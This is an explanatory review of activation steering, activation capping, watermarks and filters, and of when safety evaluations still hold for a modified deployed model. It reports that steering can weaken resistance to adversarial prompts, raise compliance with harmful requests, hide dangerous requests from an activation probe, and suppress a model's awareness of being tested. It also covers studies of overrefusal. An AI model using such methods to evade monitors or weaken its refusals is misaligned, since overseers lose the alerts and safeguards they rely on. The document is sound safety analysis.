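Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies contrastive activation addition, a standard version of the steering recipe in which each pair consists of one prompt with two opposite answers. For sycophancy, one answer flatters the user and the other doesn't. With a few hundred such prompts, the vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference in activations at the answer:

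$$v_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\big).$$

Here $h^{+}_{i,\ell}$ and $h^{-}_{i,\ell}$ are the activations for the two answers to prompt $i$.

If activations had only two numbers, one pair of answers might differ by (3, 1) and another by (1, −1). The steering vector is the average of these differences, (2, 0). The differences in the second number were accidental and cancelled out. But if the flattering answers also tend to be longer, that difference doesn't cancel, and the vector will push the model towards longer answers as well as flattering ones.

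The layer to steer has to be found by trial. Raj tried every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested nine neighbouring layers at strengths $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. Counting from zero, the best layers fell between layers 11 and 16 of 32 in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and between layers 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Activations are longer in some layers and models than in others, so Raj also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. If the steering vector has length 5 and activations typically have length 50, then $\alpha = 2$ adds a vector of length 10, which is 20% of the typical activation length.

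### How far a model can be steered

Raj steered the four models up and down on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, which makes 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science and HellaSwag for common sense. The lower confidence bound on the change in score had to stay within the limit, which is stricter than requiring only the measured change to do so. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. To pass, a setting had to shift the behaviour again and stay within the same limit.

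| Allowed loss | Cases where some steering fitted the budget | Of these, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty. If 8% of 1,500 answers flipped, equally in both directions, the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy would be more than a point below zero, and a vector that did not reduce accuracy would fail. Raj acknowledges that such conservative bounds may partly explain the low pass rate. Chance also plays a part, because some of the settings that fitted the budget in the first round happened to score well on those questions.

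The losses on tests outside the protected list are more worrying. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of the problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, but an average loss more than three times the budget is hard to dismiss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.6%. A plausible reason is that the model just chooses among given answers on the protected benchmarks, whereas it has to write a long solution to a mathematics problem, and the vector disturbs every token.

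Multiple-choice tests also did not reliably show how steering affected the target behaviour. When the models wrote freely, sycophancy, scored from 0 to 4, changed as intended: it rose from 2.29 to 2.77 with positive steering and fell to 1.35 with negative steering. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever direction Raj steered. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one response never ended.

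### Why usefulness falls

Part of the damage from steering comes from pushing the activations in any direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measures how much steering changed the next-token probabilities of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence was 0.019 at strength 10, 0.076 at strength 20 and 0.303 at strength 40, so doubling the strength roughly quadrupled it. Random vectors of matched strength produced between 54% and 60% as much divergence. In Raj's experiments, however, random vectors barely moved the target behaviour even when they disturbed unrelated text as much as the steering vectors did.

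At strength 20, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions. The drop is about one standard error and not significant, but the test can't rule out a loss of several points, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its capabilities.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose an explanation for why usefulness falls as steering gets stronger. They compare the probabilities of two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio measures *preference*, and the sum measures *utility*, since a model writing gibberish gives little probability to either answer. Suppose the favourable and unfavourable reviews have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 before steering, and 0.009 and 0.001 after it. Preference has risen from 3:1 to 9:1, while utility has dropped from 0.04 to 0.01.

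Their hypothesis is that training keeps activations near a thin region of the space of possible activations, and that the later layers only work reliably on activations from that region. A small push stays close to it, while a large one leaves it. They describe the decline with a "validity" factor that is highest near the region:

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

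The parameters $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$ are fitted to the data separately for positive and negative steering. On a log-odds scale, utility follows $D(\alpha)$ alone, and preference follows $D(\alpha)$ multiplied by a term proportional to $\alpha$.

For example, with $\alpha_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. The push towards the target is validity times strength, which is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 respectively. Strength 4 therefore gives no more push than strength 1 and does much more damage.

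The curves fit the measurements on two models closely, with most $R^2$ values above 0.95. But the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters, so a good fit to a smooth hump is weak evidence about what causes it. Xu and colleagues also assume, without showing it, that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility. Their account describes the shape of the decline well, but its explanation for the decline is only a reasonable guess.

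### Activation capping

If large pushes do the damage, an obvious remedy is to push only as far as necessary. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, do this with *activation capping*, which sets a floor under the activations in one direction. To find the direction, they had models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as their ordinary selves. The *Assistant Axis* is the average activation of the ordinary responses minus the average of those fully in role. At each chosen layer, the software then computes

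$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big),$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 10, an activation at 12 stays where it is, and one at 7 moves up to 10.

Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of floors and layers. The best ones capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that try to draw the model into a harmful persona. Overall performance didn't fall across four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a better trade-off than most ordinary steering achieves. But they used the same benchmarks to help choose the settings, and they added the four changes together, so a gain on one could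 offset a loss on another. Raj's experiment shows how much such a result can weaken on new questions and unprotected tests.

Capping routinely changes ordinary responses, though perhaps only slightly, because its floor is high. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, in role and out of it, which is roughly where the average ordinary response lies. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the floor and the method corrects them.

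The effects of capping are probably larger in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, located the ordinary state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only English had an average above the English floor, and languages with less text on the web tended to lie further below it. The axis also differs between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how well the capped model performs in Swahili, so nobody knows yet whether capping makes its Swahili answers worse, and good scores in English aren't evidence that it doesn't.

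Specificity is also in doubt for some uses in English, such as writing fiction. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular author's voice move the activations away from the Assistant end, so the cap would act on this kind of request from a novelist. In their case studies, the capped model still took on roles and declined only the harmful parts, which is encouraging, but none of the four benchmarks tests fiction.

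### Losing a related behaviour

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an early critique on the Alignment Forum, argued that many steering studies either didn't measure lost performance or used measures that understated it. Specificity received even less attention. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Only two covered behaviours closely related to the target, and none tested whether those behaviours survived adversarial prompts.

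Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. *General* specificity means that the model still writes fluently and scores normally on unrelated tests, so it includes capability retention. *Control* specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same. *Robust* specificity means that those behaviours also stay the same on different kinds of prompts, such as those meant to defeat the safeguards.

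Goyal and Daumé's main case is overrefusal, the habit of declining harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They aimed to reduce it while keeping refusals of harmful requests. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All five methods used training examples or constraints designed to protect those refusals, and Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strengths with both goals in mind.

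The methods generally reduced overrefusal. They also preserved general ability, except that one method cut one model's MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Models mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests, though refusal rates fell significantly, by 7 to 10 percentage points, in four of the twenty combinations of method and model. But resistance to adversarial prompts fell in all twenty, and significantly in nineteen. The methods that reduced overrefusal most tended to weaken this resistance most.

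Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that adversarial wording makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model, and the vector makes the model more likely to comply with requests that look harmless. If this is right, protecting refusals of plainly worded harmful requests can't solve the problem, because the adversarially worded ones are in a different part of the activation space. They doubt that tuning the vector on known attacks would protect against new ones.

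They found the same pattern in a task unrelated to refusals. They steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory when the two conflict. The models followed the document more often and could still answer from memory without one, but irrelevant or misleading documents confused them more easily. A vector can therefore pass every test on ordinary prompts and still weaken the same behaviour on prompts of another kind. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, using stress tests designed to resemble deployment. Many of the methods they examined produced effects that depended on the prompt rather than a stable shift in the model's internal state.

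Steering sometimes misses its target and changes something else. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, tested steering intended to reduce social bias. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in models that had only learned to continue text, but in fine-tuned models, which had received further training, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

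Raedler and colleagues warn that an aggregate score can make a model look less biased when it produces as many stereotypes as before. In an invented example, a model's completions are 40% stereotyped, 40% neutral and 20% unrelated to the question. If steering turns half of the unrelated completions into neutral ones, the ratio of neutral to stereotyped completions improves from 1:1 to 5:4, although 40% of all completions are still stereotyped. Raedler and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that steering along one direction disturbs more of the others. Since nearly all commercial assistants are fine-tuned, this interference would affect the models that companies are most likely to steer.

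### Forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered each of three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, towards and away from about 50 behaviours from a list of 67, which included explaining in depth and spotting harmful intent. Another model graded every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

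Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. A typical one moved the grade by 0.20 to 0.25, while random vectors moved grades by about 0.007. These figures compare the two ends of the usable range of strengths, so moderate steering should have smaller effects.

A single contrast between elaborate and terse responses accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects. For instance, steering a model to take more initiative also tends to make its explanations deeper. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gives the related explanation that behaviours share a small number of internal directions, so steering one also affects others.

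A popular safety check compares the steering vector with the vector for a behaviour worth protecting, such as refusal, and passes if their cosine similarity is near zero. Ong and colleagues show that this check is unreliable. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects have opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that affect each other significantly. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it must mispredict one of the two effects in these pairs. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and its best variant explained 23%. For refusal, higher similarity did not go with a larger measured effect.

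They propose a forecast that requires only unsteered text:

1. Record the activations at two layers while the model writes one or two thousand ordinary responses.
2. For each behaviour $j$, train a probe $r_j$ that recognises the behaviour from the activations at the later layer.
3. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. Forecast the effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ as $\langle W v_i, r_j\rangle$.

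The fourth step passes the push through the intervening layers and checks whether the result looks like behaviour $j$. The forecast for $i$'s effect on $j$ can differ from the forecast for $j$'s effect on $i$, because the method uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one.

For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size, which depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general. Forecast and measured side effects had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with at least 0.79 between two halves of the measurements. The forecast is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the test, because about a quarter of even its strongest predictions have the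 wrong direction. One weakness of the measurements is that human raters reproduced the grader's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours, although a second model agreed closely with the grader.

### Replacing the steered layer

If behaviours overlap inside a layer, another option is to rebuild the layer. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace part of one layer with a *transcoder*, a wider network that does the same job with only a few of its units active at a time. They train it together with a temporary steering vector, with three goals: steering should strengthen the target behaviour, it should leave protected behaviour unchanged, and all outputs should match the original model's when steering is off. They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit a new one by an ordinary method.

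Their target was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and the behaviour they wanted to protect was refusal of harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from three collections not used in training. The method that produced the vectors accounts only for the target.

| Model | Not steered | Steered, original layer | Steered, replaced layer |
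|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |

Steering the smaller Gemma model to accept correction made it nearly four times as likely to help with harmful requests. Replacing the steering vectors removed most of that side effect. The new vectors still increased the target behaviour in all three models.

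However, the replacement changes the model even when steering is off. The corrigibility score rose by 1.4 to 5.0 points before Yu and colleagues added any vector. In Gemma-3-12B, the replacement and steering together raised the score from 73.2% to 84.1%, and nearly half of that rise came from the replacement alone. Because the method trains new weights, it isn't purely an inference-time intervention. A company that used it would have to compare the steered model with the original one, because a comparison with the rebuilt model would leave out the replacement's effect.

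### Activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. Companies often test models by varying the prompts, but because of this result, even a thorough set of prompts on the reference system may not reveal how the steered model would behave.

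The intuition is that there are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A push from one of these points is very unlikely to land exactly on another. The proof makes this precise:

1. For a fixed prompt, each activation is an *analytic* function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
2. A steering vector built from average differences is a combination of activations, so it is analytic too. The same is true of the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces without steering.
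3. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of inputs with no volume. For example, $x^2 - 2$ is zero at just two points, and a random $x$ has no chance of hitting either. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero.
4. Training starts from random weights, so the distance is zero with probability zero. An earlier result about prompts shows that a finite amount of training doesn't spoil this kind of argument. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any of them match is also zero.

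A vector built specifically to make one match happen doesn't escape the result, because the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

The proof assumes that the layers use smooth functions such as GELU, that the initial weights are random and that the arithmetic is exact. Real computers round numbers, and Mishra and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't cover this. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once they are longer than about 4,200 tokens. Some prompts must then share an activation, but this doesn't imply that any of them produces the same activation as steering does.

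They also looked for matches in three small models. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The ordinary activations nearest to the steered ones nearly always came from the original prompt, even with strong steering. They then added many examples of the steered behaviour to the prompt. With enough examples the model behaved similarly, but its activations were further from the steered ones than before.

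The theorem concerns only exact equality of internal states. Steering at a billionth of the usual strength would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, without changing a word of the output. Different states can also lead to the same text, as the experiment with examples suggests. So Mishra and colleagues go beyond their proof when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. They leave open whether some prompt can come close to a steered state.

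The result still matters for safety tests because no amount of prompting puts the reference system into the exact states in which the steered model runs. The company therefore can't assume that the reference system's test results carry over, and has to repeat the tests with steering switched on. Getting harmful behaviour from a model by steering it also doesn't show that a user who can only type prompts could get the same behaviour. This applies to tests that use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, even if the model doesn't notice the steering. A failure in such a test is a reason to look for a prompt that causes it, but doesn't prove that one exists.

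### The case for steering

Defenders of steering can fairly say that critics hold it to an unusual standard. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off between preference and utility when they fine-tuned a model, so switching from steering to fine-tuning may not avoid side effects. A steering vector is also easy to switch off, so developers can easily compare the steered model directly with the reference system.

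Testers have ways to look for side effects. *SteeringControl* (2025) presents a benchmark that steers one behaviour and measures others. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that searches for changes nobody listed in advance. It compares responses to the same prompts with and without the intervention and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, checking 66 behaviours at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms even if nothing had changed.

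Most promisingly, steering need not act all the time. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, MERA, that uses a probe to predict whether the model is about to make an error and steers only if the prediction passes a threshold. The paper's own method adjusts the strength at every token, using the largest push that keeps the activation within the range of 95% of examples that naturally show the target behaviour. On average, it steered all six models tested more effectively than a fixed strength did, while the text stayed plausible.

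Steering that acts only when a trigger fires has the same guarantee as an output filter. For any prompt, its total variation distance from the reference system is at most the share of responses in which the trigger fires. Methods that adjust the strength at every token lack this guarantee because they may act in every response. The Assistant Axis cap with its published floor also lacks it, because a response of several hundred tokens will almost certainly drop below the floor at some point.

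A trigger that seldom turns steering on limits how much steering harms ordinary users, but it also has to fire when steering is needed. The trigger reads the same activations that steering changes, and Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests produce activations much like those of harmless requests. A company that relies on a trigger therefore has to test it on disguised harmful requests as well as on ordinary traffic.

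## What different safety claims require

Companies seldom repeat every safety test after each change to how a model runs. Instead they rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. The reference system passed a safety evaluation, so it has some safety property $S$.
2. The intervention preserves behaviour in sense $C$.
3. $S$ depends only on what $C$ preserves.
4. Therefore the deployed system also has $S$.

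The argument is valid, but people often misapply it because they don't specify $S$ and $C$. For example, a company can prove that its watermark preserves each individual response, then rely on a safety property that depends on several responses together.

### Where the transfer can fail

An evaluation covers one configuration of a model. Anthropic's system card specifies whether each evaluation used Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights. Tests of Mythos 5 show what the model can do without the extra safeguards in Fable 5, the version the public gets. If Mythos 5 can't complete a dangerous task, Fable 5 can't either, unless the model it falls back on can. But a low rate of harmful answers from Fable 5 is no evidence of a low rate from Mythos 5.

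GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations have largely focused on standard public deployment. They cover other settings less consistently, such as programmes that give vetted users wider access, even though these settings may materially change the risk. A company that exempts approved biologists from a filter can't rely on tests it ran with the filter on to assess the risk for those users.

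Passing a test also leaves some uncertainty, and approximate preservation uses up part of the safety margin. Suppose a company will accept a harm rate of at most 1%, and its tests show that the reference system's rate is below 0.8%. An intervention with a total variation distance of 0.001 on every prompt could raise that bound to 0.9%, and one with a ratio bound of 1.1 could raise it to 0.88%, so the deployed system would still pass. If the tests had only shown a rate below 0.95%, either intervention could push the rate over the limit.

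Evidence of preservation has to apply to the software that is actually running. A proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements it, and a test doesn't cover settings that were changed afterwards. Camargo (2026) points out in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that a company can change its inference-time policies without changing the model's name or weights.

Some safety properties also depend on things outside the model. If $w(x)$ is the share of requests that consist of prompt $x$, and $h(x)$ is the chance of a harmful response to it, the overall harm rate is

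$$H = \sum_x w(x)\,h(x).$$

Suppose 1% of requests are risky, each with a 2% chance of a harmful response, and the rest are harmless. The overall harm rate is 0.02%. If a company announces a new safeguard and the publicity doubles the share of risky requests, the rate rises to 0.04%, even if the model's distribution of responses to each request stays the same.

### Six claims and their criteria

For each of six common safety claims, the table gives the weakest criterion discussed so far that would support it and a tempting but inadequate substitute.

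| Safety claim | Weakest sufficient criterion | Tempting substitute that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The average response is no more harmful | Per-response equality | Correct average probabilities for each token taken alone |
| Repeated attempts are no more dangerous, and checks that compare responses still work | Joint equality | Per-response equality |
| A very rare catastrophe stays very rare | Ratio bound | Small total variation distance |
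| The system still can't do something dangerous | No gain in capability | Capability retention |
| Investigators can replay an incident on the reference system | Same output from the same seed | Joint equality |
| A fix broke nothing else | Specificity | Capability retention |

An intervention is guaranteed not to raise average harm, under every definition of harm, if and only if per-response equality holds. Equality is sufficient because harm is a score for a single response. It is necessary because, if the response distributions with and without the intervention differ, some response has become more likely, and average harm rises under a definition that counts only that response as harmful.

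An intervention can preserve each token's average probability and still make harm more likely. Suppose a medical answer states a dose twice, with a 1% chance of an error each time. The patient is harmed only if both statements are wrong, because a mismatch would prompt a call to the pharmacist. If the errors are independent, harm occurs once in 10,000 answers. If a watermark reuses its random numbers at the second statement, harm occurs once in 100 answers, even though each token's average probability is unchanged.

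Safety claims about several responses require the intervention to preserve their joint distribution. Suppose an agent can issue a large refund only if two runs of a model both judge the request genuine, and each run wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent requests. If the runs are independent, 1% of fraudulent requests get through, but if an intervention makes the runs always agree, this rises to 10%, even though each run is as accurate as before.

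Coupling can also make a set of responses more likely to include a harmful one. Suppose a service spreads its random numbers evenly so that users who press "regenerate" see more variety. Every hundred responses use exactly one number from each hundredth of the range from 0 to 1. If a response is harmful whenever its number is below 0.01, each response has a 1% chance of being harmful. Every hundred responses will include a harmful one, whereas a hundred independent responses would include at least one about 63% of the time.

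Joint equality has to cover as many responses as the claim does, two for the refund check and perhaps thousands for a persistent attacker. It also has to cover responses to separate requests if the attacker can send them. If the attacker rewords prompts after seeing each answer, the claim needs a stronger criterion, such as undetectability as Christ, Gunn and Zamir define it.

For rare catastrophes, a ratio bound is necessary because a small total variation distance can still multiply a tiny probability many times. But the bound doesn't have to be tight. Suppose the reference system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe with each response and gives a billion responses a year. It would then cause an average of 0.001 catastrophes a year. If the company would accept 0.01, it can tolerate an intervention that makes a catastrophe up to ten times as likely with each response.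 The expected number then rises by at most a factor of ten, even if the responses aren't independent.

A claim that a system is unable to do something dangerous requires a one-sided test. If $A_k$ is the reference system's score on dangerous-capability test $k$ and $A'_k$ the deployed system's score, the criterion is

$$A'_k \le A_k + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } k \text{ on a stated list.}$$

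Capability retention limits change in the opposite direction. It rules out a large loss of capability but allows any gain, so a system could satisfy it while becoming much better at designing weapons.

Anthropic already uses one-sided reasoning between models. Its system card indicates that the company judged Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 unable to automate the work of large research teams partly because a more capable earlier model could not do so either. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier Claude model, so the company had to test it directly.

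Testers need to bring out the most that each system can do. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of dangerous tasks when asked plainly, but 60% when testers overcome its refusals. Steering that makes the model more compliant might raise the plain score to 40% without adding any knowledge. The model could already do many of the tasks, so the original claim that it couldn't rested on a poor test.

Replaying an incident requires the same output, so equal probabilities are not enough. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records after a response that the model gives once in 10,000 times. An investigator who reruns the prompt a thousand times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that response, even if the watermarked and reference systems meet joint equality. With the original random numbers and identical arithmetic, one run reproduces it. The investigator can then change one line of the prompt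 and see whether the agent still deletes the records. If the company has kept the watermark key and every other setting, it can replay the watermarked system instead, so the reference system doesn't need to match.

Specificity is the right criterion for a claim that a fix broke nothing else. None of the equality criteria suits this claim, because a fix has to change something. Capability retention is too weak, as shown by the steering methods that mostly preserved general ability but weakened resistance to adversarial prompts. Specificity only covers a stated list of behaviours, so the claim applies only to that list, which should include how well existing safeguards hold up under attack.

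### Interventions that fail in combination

Two interventions that each preserve behaviour on their own can change it when they run together. Suppose a company's filter rejects "overcast" and regenerates, then refuses after three failed attempts. If each attempt uses fresh random numbers, "overcast" comes up three times in a row 6.4% of the time, so 93.6% of users see "grey".

Adding a Gumbel-max watermark that meets per-response equality raises the refusal rate, averaged over keys, from 6.4% to 40%. With a fixed key and the same prompt, the software makes the same choice at every attempt. For 40% of keys that choice is "overcast", so the filter rejects all three attempts and the user gets a refusal. If the company sets no limit on attempts, the software never stops with those keys.

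Both original claims were true. The watermark preserved the distribution of a single response, and the filter regenerated correctly as long as each attempt was independent. But regeneration makes the response a user sees depend on several hidden attempts, so the watermark must preserve the joint distribution of those attempts, even if every user sees only one response.

Giving each attempt its own key, or sharing a context history between attempts, solves the problem. With a shared history, however, text on subjects the filter often blocks will carry less of the watermark and so be harder to detect.

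The same combination can make a system safer on other prompts. In the earlier example of a dangerous prompt, unlimited regeneration raised the share of users who saw a harmful response from 0.1% to 10%. With a fully repetitive watermark, regenerating can't produce a harmful response if the first attempt didn't, so the share stays at 0.1%. But the user may wait forever unless the company limits the number of attempts.

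Steering can interfere with a monitoring hook in a different way. Suppose a probe reads activations $h$ at the steered layer and raises an alarm when their score along a direction $r$ exceeds 5. Adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ changes the score to

$$\langle h + \alpha v,\, r\rangle = \langle h, r\rangle + \alpha\langle v, r\rangle.$$

If a dangerous request scores 6 and the steering term is −2, the score falls to 4 and the probe misses the request. The hook still changes nothing in the model, and the steering may barely affect the text, but the company no longer gets an alert that its safety case may depend on.

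Guarantees do combine if the company measures each change with the earlier ones in place. Let $M_0$ be the reference system, $M_1$ the system with a watermark, and $M_2$ the system with both a watermark and a filter. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(M_0, M_2) \le \mathrm{TV}(M_0, M_1) + \mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_2).$$

Ratio bounds multiply in the same way, and exact same-seed equality carries over from one step to the next. But if one team compares the watermark with $M_0$ and another compares the filter with $M_0$, neither has measured the step from $M_1$ to $M_2$. Both reports can be correct without establishing anything about the system users receive.

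### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulation has its own version of the transfer argument. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025 and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

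Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define when a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Providers make this judgement separately for each major risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or loss of human control. A model qualifies if:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
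2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

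Providers must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as errors in measurement.

The benchmark condition is a one-sided test of capability, which suits a claim that a model can't help build a weapon. It is less suitable for claims about manipulation or loss of control, where a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. It also only makes sense for tests on which a higher score means more danger, unlike a test of resistance to attacks, where a lower score means more danger.

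Steering that weakens a model's resistance to adversarial prompts could therefore pass the benchmark condition. It should fail the condition about known and foreseeable differences, but only if the provider looks for the effect or ought to expect it. Published evidence that steering often has this effect makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance.

The definition doesn't mention coupling between responses. A fixed-key watermark could leave every benchmark score the same on average while disabling a safeguard that relies on several independent verdicts. A provider who knew this would have to count it as a difference in safeguards, but one who looked only at benchmark scores would have no reason to notice it.

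The reference model also needs to be safe. It can qualify if it has gone through a full risk assessment and the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing these rules, has received the report. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code was published, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In that case, the first premise of the transfer argument may rest only on a lack of evidence that the model is unsafe.

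If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That work can include an independent external evaluation and a published summary of the model's safety report, since "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt from both.

The Code requires a new assessment when a provider has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at inference, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. A provider that is deliberately changing a model must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for "similarly safe or safer" models.

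These rules depend on the effect of a change, so an intervention can require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. A watermark that meets per-response equality probably wouldn't require one. Steering that makes a model materially more willing to help attackers should require one, as should removing a filter that the safety case relies on. Loosening a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, is less clear because it depends on whether the new exceptions let through only harmless requests.

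Providers are the first to judge what counts as "material" or "negligible". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this leaves a gap in enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but companies don't have to disclose their choices about what "safe" means or when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. It could naturally include the criterion for "unchanged" and its margin.

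The Code's incident rules require a provider to analyse the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any failure of its safeguards, and to keep the records for at least five years. An ordinary log of prompts and responses may be enough for that. The rules don't require the provider to be able to rerun the event, which would also mean keeping the random numbers, watermark key, software version and number format.

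### Disclosing interventions that preserve behaviour

Camargo's paper gives one reason for a company to disclose an intervention even if it changes nothing that matters, although the paper is mainly about interventions that do change behaviour. It proves that someone who sees only a system's outputs can't tell whether a tendency comes from the weights or from an adjustment at inference time.

To prove this, let $P$ be the model's token probabilities and $Q$ any other distribution that is zero wherever $P$ is zero. Adding $\ln(Q(w)/P(w))$ to the score of each token $w$ with positive probability under $Q$, and ruling out all other tokens, turns $P$ into $Q$. For example, the weather model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.4. Adding 0.56 to the score for "overcast" and subtracting 0.69 from the score for "grey" raises the probability of "overcast" to 0.7. A different model, trained to write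 "overcast" 70% of the time, would produce the same outputs without any adjustment.

Camargo mainly worries that a company could use such adjustments to favour a sponsor's product or a political framing while the assistant appears neutral. The paper is conceptual and doesn't establish that any major provider does this. But it helps explain why disclosure matters even for an intervention that preserves behaviour today. A company could later use the same software that changes how a model picks tokens to favour a brand, and users would still see the same model name. Users who noticed a change in behaviour couldn't trace it to that software from the outputs alone.

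Developers have a more immediate reason to want disclosure, because an intervention that preserves behaviour for a chat user can still break a developer's product. Someone who builds a majority vote or a regenerating filter on top of a model needs to know if the model has a fixed-key watermark. A claim that behaviour is "unchanged" is useful to that developer only if the company also says what criterion it used.

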